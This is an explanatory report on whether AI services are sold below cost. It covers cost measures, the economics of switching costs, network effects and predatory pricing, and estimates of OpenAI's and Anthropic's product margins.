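# How subsidized AI pricing distorts adoption, dependence and forecasts

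## What it means to sell AI below cost

OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors give some of their services away and sell others at prices that may not cover the cost of providing them. Journalists often compare the practice with the cheap taxi rides and meal deliveries that venture capital paid for in the 2010s. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* makes this comparison and predicts that the low prices will end. Other observers reply that most paid use already covers its running costs, and that computing is getting cheaper fast enough to close any remaining gap. DSHR's Blog (2026) complains that estimates of the size of the subsidy vary widely. One reason is probably that the two sides often mean different things by "cost".

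### What the customer buys

Inference means running a trained model to answer a request, as distinct from training it. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and sellers measure use by counting them. Developers who build AI into their own software usually connect to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay a published price per million tokens. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens of input (the text the model reads) and $10 per million of output (the text it writes). It lists Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. A developer who sends Sonnet 2,000 tokens and gets 500 back pays 0.9 cents.

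People who chat with an AI rarely see these prices. A free account allows limited use, and a subscription allows more for a fixed monthly fee, such as $20 for Claude Pro or $100 or $200 for the Max plans. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) explains that the fee in effect buys credits, which each model and type of token uses up at its own rate. The subscriber sees only the percentage used over five hours and over seven days, and the seller can change the rates without announcing it. Companies use these personal plans too. Axios, citing figures from Ramp, a firm that tracks business expenses, reports that 28 percent of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February went through consumer subscriptions.

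### Why each request costs money

Another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model costs money to produce. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law (2026)*, a study of token prices, points out that a token is used up when consumed, so nobody can store or resell it like an e-book, and the seller has to produce each one using chip time, memory bandwidth and energy. The money spent on training is already sunk, and further requests don't add to it.

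*From Hype to ROI (2026)*, which compares paying for an API with running a model oneself, calculates the cost of running a model by multiplying the number of chips by their hourly cost and the hours they run. The number of chips depends on how many are needed to hold one copy of the model and how many copies are needed to meet demand. In a hypothetical case where eight chips at $3 an hour each produce 2,000 tokens a second in total, an hour costs $24 and yields 7.2 million tokens, so a million tokens cost $3.33. If customers send only enough requests to use half of that capacity, the cost per million doubles.

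*From Hype to ROI* gives an upper bound on cost because it leaves out the savings operators get from processing many requests together in batches and reusing stored results from earlier in a conversation. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics (2026)* concludes that the cost of a token varies with the generation of chip, the mix of requests in a batch and the layout of memory. Cost also depends on how quickly each user receives an answer, a trade-off that Erdil (2025) models in *Inference economics of language models*. Outsiders who know a model's API price therefore still know rather little about what the seller spends to serve it.

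Much of that spending happens before any user sends a request. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and they compare it to an airline that must pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats fill. One more request costs the company little beyond electricity when chips are idle, but when they are all in use it displaces another request or requires the company to rent more chips. A price is therefore best compared with the average cost over months, including idle hours.

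### Which cost?

Three measures of cost are common. Serving cost is the computing cost of answering users' requests. A wider measure adds the staff who run and support the product, along with sales and administration. Full cost adds research, training and the capital a company needs to keep offering the product. A subsidy is the amount by which a price falls below one of these measures, so a claim that AI is subsidized is unclear unless it specifies which one.

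Take an invented writing assistant with 100,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month.

| Measure of cost | Cost per subscriber per month | Result at a price of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | $12 | $8 surplus |
| Serving cost plus staff and sales | $18 | $2 surplus |
| Full cost, with research and training | $28 | $8 loss |

An AI company's owner could say that every subscription makes money while a critic says that investors pay $8 a month towards each one, and both could be right if they count different costs. OpenAI's profitability also depends on which costs are counted. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) compared its revenue for late 2025 with progressively broader sets of costs. They found a gross margin of about 30 percent on the narrowest set, rough break-even on the next, and a loss once research was included.

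Full cost is the hardest of the measures to define. Sevilla and colleagues found no clear way to decide how much research to count toward a given model, such as whether to include the earlier models it built on or the experiments that failed. They counted spending from the four months before its release and described the result as illustrative. Full cost per customer also depends on the number of customers. The invented company spends $1 million a month on research and training, which comes to $10 each for 100,000 subscribers or $2 each for 500,000.

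Two other commonly used figures do not measure subsidy. The first is what a subscriber's usage would cost at API prices. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that this can reach $14,000 on a $200 ChatGPT plan. The comparison shows how much cheaper the plan is than the API for someone who uses it to the limit, but not what OpenAI spends on that person, because API prices may include a large margin. The second figure is the ratio of revenue to computing expense. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, explains that Anthropic calls this ratio "compute efficiency". Sacra cautions that the expense includes more than the computing used to serve customers, so the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

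Outsiders can estimate the serving cost of open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters. Any company can run these models and undercut a host that charges too much. The blogger Goedecke therefore argues that the going rate of about 87 cents per million output tokens for one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is probably close to what it costs to serve. The argument assumes that the competing hosts are not selling at a loss.

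### Who pays the difference

When a company sells AI below cost, someone else covers the difference. Investors are the obvious source. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took 74 percent of all venture funding in February. Lenders contribute too. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below serving cost and that private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, finances them.

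Paying customers help cover the cost of serving free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. If the invented writing assistant also had 900,000 free accounts, each costing 50 cents a month to serve, they would cost $450,000 a month, or $4.50 per subscriber. The $2 surplus in the middle row of the table would become a loss of $2.50, even though the paid product had not changed.

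Within a flat-rate plan, light users subsidize heavy ones. The $12 average in the example could consist of nine subscribers in ten who cost $4 each and one in ten who costs $84. Each heavy user then gets $64 more computing a month than the fee covers, but the company still makes money on the plan overall. Customers who pay by the token may also be subsidizing subscribers. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring Anthropic about 10 percent of its revenue and can take up over 40 percent of its inference computing. Sacra puts subscriptions at 21 percent of revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The two may define subscriptions differently. With Sacra's figure, the ratio of subscriptions' computing share to their revenue share would be about half as large.

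Cloud companies can subsidize AI companies by supplying computing cheaply. Microsoft reportedly does this for OpenAI, according to Axios, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that about 81 percent of OpenAI's direct cost of providing its products went to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. The discount never appears as a loss in the AI company's accounts but lowers its recorded serving cost, so a product can look self-supporting because its supplier is absorbing part of the bill. OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue, which Sevilla and colleagues put at about 20 percent.

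AI companies may also make up for low prices in less familiar ways. The investor Tunguz interprets Meta's low API prices as a barter in which the company gives up about $1.24 per million tokens in exchange for data to train its next models. Advertisers may eventually pay for free accounts, since OpenAI has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free tier. If advertising revenue covered the cost of serving those accounts, they would no longer be subsidised by that measure, though they would still be free to users.

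### Cheap for other reasons

A falling price is weak evidence of a subsidy. Suppose that better chips halve the invented assistant's serving cost to $6 and its owner cuts the fee from $20 to $15. The price falls by a quarter, but the full cost falls to $22, so the gap between them shrinks from $8 to $7. Efficiency gains and subsidies both lower prices in the real market, and a price list does not show how much each contributes. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent in 2026, and Axios attributes part of the longer decline in token prices to more efficient inference. An observer in Fortune (2026) gave two other reasons, that labs had no choice but to cut prices and that customers moved to simpler, cheaper models. The move to cheaper models lowers the average price paid even if no seller changes its prices.

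A free tier can also be a form of advertising. Sevilla and colleagues describe the computing that OpenAI spends on free users as its main way of promoting its products, and they think the company's reported sales and marketing figure for the first half of 2025 included it while the 2024 figure did not. How a company classifies this spending changes its apparent profit. If the invented company counts the $4.50 per subscriber that it spends on free users as a serving cost, its gross margin is 17.5 percent. If it counts the same money as marketing, the margin is 40 percent. The free tier may even be worthwhile as advertising. If 1 percent of free users subscribe each month, the company pays $50 for each new subscriber and earns that back, at $8 a month over serving cost, in a little more than six months. This calculation no longer holds if few users convert, or if many sign-ups come from people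 who only want the tokens. *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* (Singh, 2026), by an executive at the payments company Stripe, describes such sign-ups as a growing drain on margins.

### Three possible distortions

The worry about cheap AI consists of three claims, each of which may be true of only some products. None follows from a subsidy alone, so each needs its own evidence.

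One claim is that people use more AI than they would if they paid its full cost. How much more depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one percent. The invented assistant would have to raise its price by 40 percent, to $28, to cover its full cost. Its use would then fall by about a fifth if the elasticity were 0.5, but by only about 4 percent if it were 0.1. Flat fees can also increase use, even when the plan as a whole makes money, because a subscriber who is under the limit pays nothing for the next request and so may use more than they would at a metered price.

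The next claim is that customers who arrived because of a low price cannot easily leave when it rises. This covers two situations that need different evidence. In lock-in, a customer stays with one supplier because switching would take too much money or time, or reduce quality too much. In dependence proper, the customer could change supplier but can no longer do without AI at all, because skills, staffing or working habits have changed. There is reason to doubt lock-in, at least. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can walk away at any time, and Sacra observes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models appear. However, customers whose contracts let them leave may still have to rewrite software and retrain staff to do so.

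Anyone who projects the spread of AI, or its effect on the economy, from today's use assumes that today's prices will last. If those prices are temporary, the projection will be too high. But a discounted price can become permanent if costs fall to meet it. If the invented assistant's serving cost fell from $12 to $4, its full cost would be exactly $20. The full cost would also be $20 if serving cost stayed the same, the number of subscribers grew fivefold, and spending on research and staff per subscriber changed as in the example. However, the amount of computing each customer uses is growing. An AI agent working through a long task may call the model many times, so a subscriber who starts delegating such tasks could cost more to serve next year than this year, even if the price of a token falls. Any forecast that assumes the $20 fee will last therefore depends on guesses about both computing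 per user and the number of users, and could be wrong about either.

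## Economic theory: why firms sell at a loss and what follows

Whether a low price will last also depends on why the seller charges it. A firm may sell at a loss because customers will find it hard to leave, because a product with many users attracts more, because experience will cut its costs, or because it wants a rival to fail. Audacy, in *AI may never be this cheap again*, says AI is priced low to keep users hooked, and notes that OpenAI expects to burn $14 billion in 2026. But the motive can't be inferred from a loss of that size, and some of these motives don't require the price to rise.

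### Losing money now to charge more later

Switching costs are the money, time or quality that customers lose by changing supplier. The economist Paul Klemperer worked out in the 1980s how they affect prices, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the research that followed. Its core model has two identical firms, one customer and two periods, and neither firm can promise in advance what it will charge in the second. The firm that wins the customer can later charge the rival's price plus the switching cost. Both firms foresee this, so their competition for the customer pushes the opening price below cost.

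Suppose that serving a user costs a firm $10 a month and the firm charges $6 a month for the first year. It loses $48 on each user. The next year a rival offers an equally good service at its own cost of $10 a month, but switching would cost the user $60, or $5 a month over the year. The user will stay at any price up to $15 a month, and at that price the firm earns $60 above its cost that year. If every user stays, the firm gains $12 per user over the two years. If 80 percent stay, it earns an average of $48 per original user in the second year and breaks even.

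The share of users who must stay is the first-year loss divided by the switching cost. The table applies this rule to other switching costs, with the same $48 loss.

| Switching cost | Highest price in year two | Share who must stay to break even | Two-year result per original user if 50% stay | If 80% stay | If all stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $12.50 | Cannot break even | −$33 | −$24 | −$18 |
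| $48 | $14 | 100% | −$24 | −$9.60 | $0 |
| $60 | $15 | 80% | −$18 | $0 | +$12 |
| $120 | $20 | 40% | +$12 | +$48 | +$72 |

These figures overstate the firm's profit in several ways. They leave out the cost of capital. If investors want a 25 percent return on the $48, the firm has to earn $60 per user in the second year, which a $60 switching cost allows only if every user stays. The figures also depend on the service being worth at least $15 a month to users, who might otherwise give up AI altogether. And switching costs vary among users. If they are spread evenly between $0 and $120, the average is still $60, but a price of $15 now drives away the half of users who can leave for less than $60. The firm then earns $30 per original user, the most it can earn at any price, and loses $18 on each.

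Competition also limits the gain. If all users stayed, the $12 profit would lead rivals to undercut the $6 opening price until it fell to $5. The user would then pay $60 in the first year and $180 in the second, which together equal the cost of providing two years of service. Farrell and Klemperer stress that the low opening price is not predatory in this case. The customer receives the later overcharge in advance, as a first-year discount.

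But Farrell and Klemperer explain that when people buy more at lower prices, firms sell too much in the first period and too little in the second. An AI customer might run thousands of trivial requests while the price is low and then give up useful ones when it rises, though a request costs the same to serve in both years. Very low opening prices also attract customers who never intend to pay the later price, such as the sign-ups for free tokens that Stripe's Singh complained about. Farrell and Klemperer also point out that firms can exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality instead of raising prices, and an AI company could do this by reducing how much use a subscription allows.

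Prices jump most clearly from bargain to overcharge when the seller can charge old and new customers different prices, as in individually negotiated contracts. A company with one public price list has to compromise, because a price that exploits existing customers also puts off new ones. In the models that Farrell and Klemperer review, prices are lower in fast-growing markets, where new customers matter more. This suggests that AI subscribers on public plans may get low prices while the user base is growing quickly, and that large companies could face increases sooner, when they renew their contracts.

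### When a rival pays the user to leave

Farrell and Klemperer mention telephone companies that paid customers to switch and credit-card issuers that charged less interest on balances moved from another card. An AI company could similarly offer free credits or have its engineers rewrite a customer's software. If a rival covers the whole $60 switching cost at the end of the first year, the user can leave at no cost. The original firm can then charge no more than $10 and never recovers its $48.

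The rival would itself spend $60 on the offer, and will make it only if it expects to earn that back from the third year on. Its chances depend on what the switching cost consists of. If the cost was mostly the effort of learning a new product, the user now knows both products and can go back without repeating that effort. If every move requires fresh work, such as transferring files or reconnecting software, the user is as tied to the new supplier as they were to the old one.

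Prices therefore rise less sharply in a market that lasts many years than in the two-year example. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model in which firms can enter freely and a fixed share of customers leaves each year. With a $60 switching cost, a fifth of customers leaving each year and no required return on capital, new customers pay $6 a month and existing ones pay $11. The existing supplier can't charge $15, because a rival would offer the customer $6 and the switching cost adds only $5 a month to that. The supplier earns $12 a year from each customer who remains, which over the average customer's stay recovers the $48 it lost at the start.

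The number of rivals also affects profit. With only two firms, a customer who leaves has only one alternative, and that firm can keep some profit. With three or more, at least two compete for each departing customer. Farrell and Klemperer report that in a model by Taylor this competition eliminates expected profit, because firms earn more than cost only on their existing customers and have already spent that money attracting them. Customers may still face higher prices in later years, even though firms expect no overall profit.

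### Why switching costs can also lower prices

In the two-period model, the firm has no reason to hold prices down in the final period because there are no later profits to gain. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) removes the final period. Customers in its model choose repeatedly among different products and lose some satisfaction when they switch from the one they last bought. Their tastes also vary between purchases, so they sometimes switch anyway. Each firm considers both present and future profit when setting its price. The authors computed the resulting prices numerically.

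As switching costs increased, average prices first fell and then rose. In one example with a unit cost of 0.5, the average price paid exceeded the price without switching costs only when the switching cost was above 4. At a switching cost of 3, customers stayed with their supplier 77 percent of the time and still paid less on average than they would have with no switching cost. When firms in the model ignored the future, prices always rose with switching costs, which indicates that competition for later sales was holding prices down.

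Dubé and colleagues also estimated from shoppers' purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine that switching costs were 15 to 60 percent of the price. In the published version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009), simulated prices were as much as 18 percent lower with switching costs than without.

Cabral (2012), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, explains why small and large switching costs have opposite effects on the average price customers pay. A small switching cost lets the current supplier raise its price a little and makes its rival cut by about as much. Each wins the next sale about half the time, so these changes cancel out in the average. Both firms also lower their prices because a customer won today is worth more in later sales, so the average price falls. When the switching cost is large, the current supplier wins nearly every sale,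 so most customers pay its higher price.

The effect of switching costs also depends on market structure and on how patient buyers and sellers are. Cabral finds that switching costs make a market more competitive when two firms are almost evenly matched or sellers are very patient, and less competitive when one seller has a clear advantage. Fabra and García's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* (2012) concludes that switching costs are a concern only in concentrated markets, although they can slow the fall in prices in the short run. Rhodes's *Re-examining the effects of switching costs* (2014) finds that they lower long-run prices unless consumers are much more patient than firms.

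The AI market seems to meet some of these conditions, since several suppliers compete and customers buy repeatedly. But the grocery estimates don't carry over directly, because orange juice shoppers reconsidered on every trip and faced a switching cost below the price of one purchase. The user in the worked example reconsiders every month and faces a switching cost of six monthly bills. If AI products are also close substitutes, the simulations by Dubé and colleagues suggest that prices begin to rise at a lower switching cost. AI companies may also become less patient. One that is struggling to raise money has to value this year's revenue more highly, which gives it a reason to start charging existing customers more even if it expects to lose some of them later.

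### Products that gain from having more users

A network effect exists when each user benefits from the presence of others. The benefit is direct in a telephone network, and indirect when, for example, many users attract software makers whose products then attract more users. Farrell and Klemperer explain that firms compete hard for early customers in such markets because people want to join the network they expect to win. Once the market tips towards one supplier, entry becomes difficult and the winner can raise its price.

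The people who pay for the discount may therefore not be those who received it. Early users might pay $6 a month, and those who arrive after the market has tipped might pay $15 because everyone they work with already uses the product. With switching costs alone, the same customers get both the discount and the later price rise. Farrell and Klemperer also note that early adopters' preferences have too much influence on which product survives, so an early discount can steer a market towards a product that later users would not have chosen.

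Direct network effects are probably weak for chatbots, because one person's answers don't improve much when a stranger opens an account. Indirect effects seem more likely, for example if developers build tools for the most popular model first. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) argues that a winner-take-all outcome is less likely in AI than it was in web browsers, because consumers use several AI products at once.

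Some low prices never need to rise. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole studied platforms that serve two groups, such as cardholders and shops, and showed in 2003 that the volume of business depends on how the platform divides its charges between them. Charging one group less than it costs to serve can be profitable permanently if that group's presence makes the other group willing to pay. Uber, which lost money for more than a decade, had to attract both riders and drivers. In the AI example, the $6 price could last indefinitely if advertisers paid the other $4. Raising it to $10 might reduce profit, because advertisers would pay less to reach fewer users.

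### Learning by doing

Making a product often teaches a firm how to make it more cheaply. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1981 that such a firm should consider more than its current unit cost when setting its price, because each sale also lowers the cost of later ones. Suppose a year of serving customers enables the firm in the example to cut its serving cost from $10 to $2 a month. At a constant price of $6, it loses $48 per customer in the first year and earns $48 in the second, so it breaks even without raising the price or making it hard for anyone to leave.

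This works only if the firm keeps the savings to itself. If a rival's cost also falls to $2, competition will push the price towards $2 and the firm won't recover its loss. Cheaper chips and published engineering methods are available to every AI company, so savings from them don't justify selling below cost to get ahead. Savings from a company's own volume might justify it, because a busy service can process more requests together and leave fewer chips idle. If Tunguz is right that Meta's prices are a payment for training data, usage can also improve the product. However, a rival with as much traffic would gain the same advantages.

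Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan showed in 1994 how learning can also reduce competition. In their model, two firms sell to a series of buyers, and under a range of conditions the firm with more past sales is more likely to make the next sale. If staying in business also involves fixed costs, the trailing firm may quit, leaving the leader with a monopoly. Customers could then end up paying more, even if the leader's early low price was a sensible investment in experience.

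### Driving out rivals, and the law

A firm that prices to eliminate a competitor expects to raise its price once the competitor is gone. To do so, it needs something to keep new competitors out, but it doesn't need switching costs. If the firm in the example bankrupted its rival and then charged $14, it would recover its $48 in a year, unless another company entered at $10 first.

Courts struggle to tell this strategy apart from ordinary competition, which also lowers prices and hurts rivals. In 1975 the American law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed treating a price as predatory if it is below marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Since marginal cost is hard to measure, they suggested using average variable cost instead, which is the total of the costs that change with output, divided by the number of units. Under their test, prices above that level would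 be lawful.

The US standard now comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett had introduced generic cigarettes at about 30 percent below the list price of branded ones, and Brown & Williamson responded with its own generics at even lower net prices. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to force up the price of generics and protect its own profits on branded cigarettes. Areeda represented Liggett before the Court and argued that Brown & Williamson's rebates had taken its prices below average variable cost.

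The Court ruled against Liggett, holding that a plaintiff must show both that its rival's price was below an appropriate measure of the rival's costs and that the rival had a reasonable prospect of recoupment, which means earning back its losses through later prices above the competitive level. Those later gains must also cover the time value of the money. The Court reasoned that without recoupment, pricing below cost simply gives consumers lower prices. At a US Federal Trade Commission event on predatory pricing, transcribed as *Competition Snuffed Out*, a speaker criticized this standard as strikingly high and said that later research had shown predation to be rational in some circumstances.

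European law requires less proof from the accuser but applies only to dominant firms. In a 1991 judgment against the chemicals group AKZO (available on the legal database BAILII), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant firm abuses its position if it prices below average variable cost to eliminate a competitor. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is an abuse only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In a later case against the packaging company Tetra Pak, the court declined to require proof that the firm could recoup its losses.

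The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) explain how it now treats such conduct. Dominance is generally unlikely below a market share of 40 percent, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have let the Commission presume harm from predatory pricing and left the dominant firm to disprove it, an approach the final text moved away from. The guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) notes, although national courts may follow them.

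All of these tests depend on which costs count as variable, which isn't obvious for AI. Suppose $7 of the $10 serving cost is rent on chips the firm has already contracted for, and $3 is electricity and other costs that vary with use. If a court treats the rent as fixed, average variable cost is $3 and a price of $6 passes the Areeda–Turner test. If the firm instead rents chips by the hour as demand requires, all $10 is variable and the same price fails. Research and training costs would probably count as fixed in either case, so a price that covers serving cost but not full cost would usually be lawful in the United States.

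### How a lawful price can still distort a market

A price can lead people to adopt too much AI without harming competition, which is what competition law protects. Suppose a user values the service in the example at $8 a month. At $6 the user buys it and is $24 better off over the year, while the firm loses $48. Together they are $24 worse off than without the sale, because the service cost $120 to provide and was worth $96 to the user. If ten firms each had one such user at the same price, and none could ever raise its price above cost, the waste would be ten times as large, but no firm could recoup its losses, so there would be no case under US law.

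The user may make other decisions because of the low price, such as dismissing a translator or building software around one supplier's model. A court that found no predation would have no reason to examine whether those decisions still made sense at $10. Forecasts based on the $6 price would be just as wrong whether or not the seller broke the law.

### Could an AI company recoup its losses?

To recoup its losses, a firm has to charge more than cost, not just end the discount. If the firm in the example raises its price from $6 to $10, it stops losing money but recovers none of the $48. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, has said there is "no world in which pricing doesn't significantly evolve", according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*. PYMNTS links the pressure on flat-rate plans to growing use, and a price rise for that reason could still leave the price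 at or below cost.

Recouping losses by eliminating rivals looks difficult. Under *Brooke Group*, a court considers whether the intended victim would give in, given the two firms' finances. Google can support its AI products with income from other businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have received a large share of venture funding. Chan and colleagues argue that the cost of serving each request favours companies that can subsidize AI from other businesses. If predation did occur, it would therefore be more plausible for a technology conglomerate to be the predator and an independent AI laboratory the victim.

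Even a successful predator would face competition from open-weight models. If the developer of one goes bankrupt, other companies can still sell the model at close to serving cost. This limits prices more tightly the better the open models suit the customer's purpose. Customers who need the very best model would have fewer alternatives, and the cost of training a new one could keep entrants out for years. This is the best reason to take seriously the possibility that a predator could recoup its losses.

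A firm might instead recover its losses without any rival failing, if the large suppliers all raised their prices together. In *Brooke Group*, the Supreme Court thought this was the least likely way for predation to succeed. The firm that cut its price bears the whole loss, but every supplier shares the later gains. A company with 30 percent of the market that lost $300 million in a price war would need the industry's profits to rise by $1 billion to recover its loss. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) describes pressure toward lower prices in June, when OpenAI was considering cuts to match any that Anthropic made.

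Cooperation between the companies might change this. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The proposals are meant to slow development for safety reasons and do not concern prices. But if new models came out less often, customers would have fewer reasons to change supplier, and it would be easier to charge them more.

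An AI company can raise prices for customers who can't easily leave without driving out its competitors. In the worked example, the firm could charge $15 while its rival offered the same service at $10, regardless of the firm's market share. Even in a market with many competitors, a small supplier could do this to a business that had built its software around the supplier's model. The customer would be protected if moving the software cost less than a few months' extra fees, or if another supplier was willing to pay for the move.

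## Company accounts: which AI products are sold below cost

The totals that OpenAI and Anthropic report cover the whole company, so they don't show whether ChatGPT Plus, Claude Max or an API model makes a profit. Outsiders have to estimate each product's profit from those totals, leaked figures and competitors' prices. On this evidence, API sales probably earn well above their serving cost and free accounts lose billions of dollars a year. Flat-rate subscriptions are harder to judge because their profit depends on how much of their allowance subscribers use.

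### What the companies lose as a whole

According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of its audited accounts, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. To break even, it would have had to charge 2.6 times as much and still sell the same amount.

The net loss was far larger, at $60.4 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge unrelated to prices. AI companies have raised money by issuing securities that investors can later convert into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do these securities, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Fair-value charges of this kind made up $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and the operating loss was only $1.26 billion.

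Anthropic has published more about itself than OpenAI has. Its *Form S-1* (2026) appeared on October 26. Companies file this document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added unaudited results for July to September, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports in detail.

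| Anthropic, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts also lowered revenue by about $600 million from the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), slightly more than the operating loss.

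Over the nine months, Anthropic's expenses exceeded its revenue by about 4 percent, so its prices overall were slightly too low by the full-cost measure. The company prefers an adjusted figure, a 15 percent operating margin in the third quarter, which excludes the donations and the shares it gives to staff. Excluding the donations seems fair for measuring what AI costs to supply. Excluding the shares is harder to justify, because without them Anthropic would presumably have to pay its engineers more in cash.

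Anthropic also needs sales to keep growing to stay close to breaking even on full cost. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, according to Sacra. Four quarters of revenue at the latest level would total $67.8 billion. Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent, by value, of the seven large infrastructure contracts listed in the October filing. If customers stopped increasing their spending, prices that roughly cover full cost now would fall well short of it within a year.

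Less public information is available about OpenAI's 2026 results. The Information reported first-quarter revenue of roughly $5.7 billion, according to Augment Pulse, an investment platform's newsletter. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, which observers expect in 2027.

### OpenAI's paying and free users

OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 includes the cost of research on models it had not yet released. To find out whether revenue from the products on sale covered their costs, Sevilla and colleagues estimated revenue and running costs for August 7 to December 11, 2025, when GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1 were OpenAI's leading models. They had only company-wide figures, so the estimate also includes ChatGPT, the API and the older models OpenAI was still selling.

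The estimate of OpenAI's revenue for the four-month GPT-5 period assumes steady exponential growth from its first billion-dollar month in July to about $1.7 billion a month at the end of the year. This gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month over the period, or $6 billion in total. The estimate of inference costs starts from a report that OpenAI kept 33 percent of its 2025 revenue after paying for inference. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies a cost of about $8.8 billion. The estimate assigns part of this cost to the GPT-5 period in proportion to revenue and adds $0.2 billion for servers and networking.

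| August 7 to December 11, 2025 | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn | Monthly figures, with exponential growth between them |
| Inference | $4bn | Reported margin for 2025, shared out by revenue |
| Staff | $1bn | 40 percent of pay, the same as inference's share of computing |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2bn | 1.6 to 2 times the 2024 level |

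To see how much errors in these inputs could change the result, they repeated the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain item at random from a plausible range. The gross margin was 30 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 25 to 45 percent. The operating margin before research was −5 percent, with an interval of −30 to 10 percent. The gross margin estimate is therefore fairly firm, but the operating result could be a sizeable loss or a modest profit. Much of the uncertainty comes from the shares that OpenAI gives its staff, because nobody outside the company knows how many of them work on running models and how many on building the next ones.

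OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5 appeared. Its gross profit in the four months after, which doesn't deduct research spending, was about $2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues consider the research figure conservative.

Judging by the audited accounts, the estimate may be slightly generous. The same assumptions applied to the whole of 2025 give costs of about $29 billion, or $31.5 billion including Microsoft's share of revenue, but OpenAI reported $34 billion. Some of the $2.5 billion difference may be acquisitions, which Sevilla and colleagues left out. If the whole difference were inference costs, the gross margin for the year would be about 14 percent instead of 33 percent.

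These margins treat paying and free users as one group. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that serving paid users cost OpenAI about $4.5 billion in 2025. Nearly all of that year's $13.1 billion in revenue must have come from those users, because OpenAI started showing advertisements only in 2026. That leaves $8.6 billion, a margin of 66 percent, which is about double the company-wide margin. After Microsoft's 20 percent share of revenue, OpenAI kept about 46 cents of each dollar paying customers spent.

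Taken together, OpenAI's paid products sold for more than they cost to serve in 2025, by a margin wide enough that large errors would not change this conclusion. But the margin is an average across all subscriptions and API customers, so an individual plan could still have lost money.

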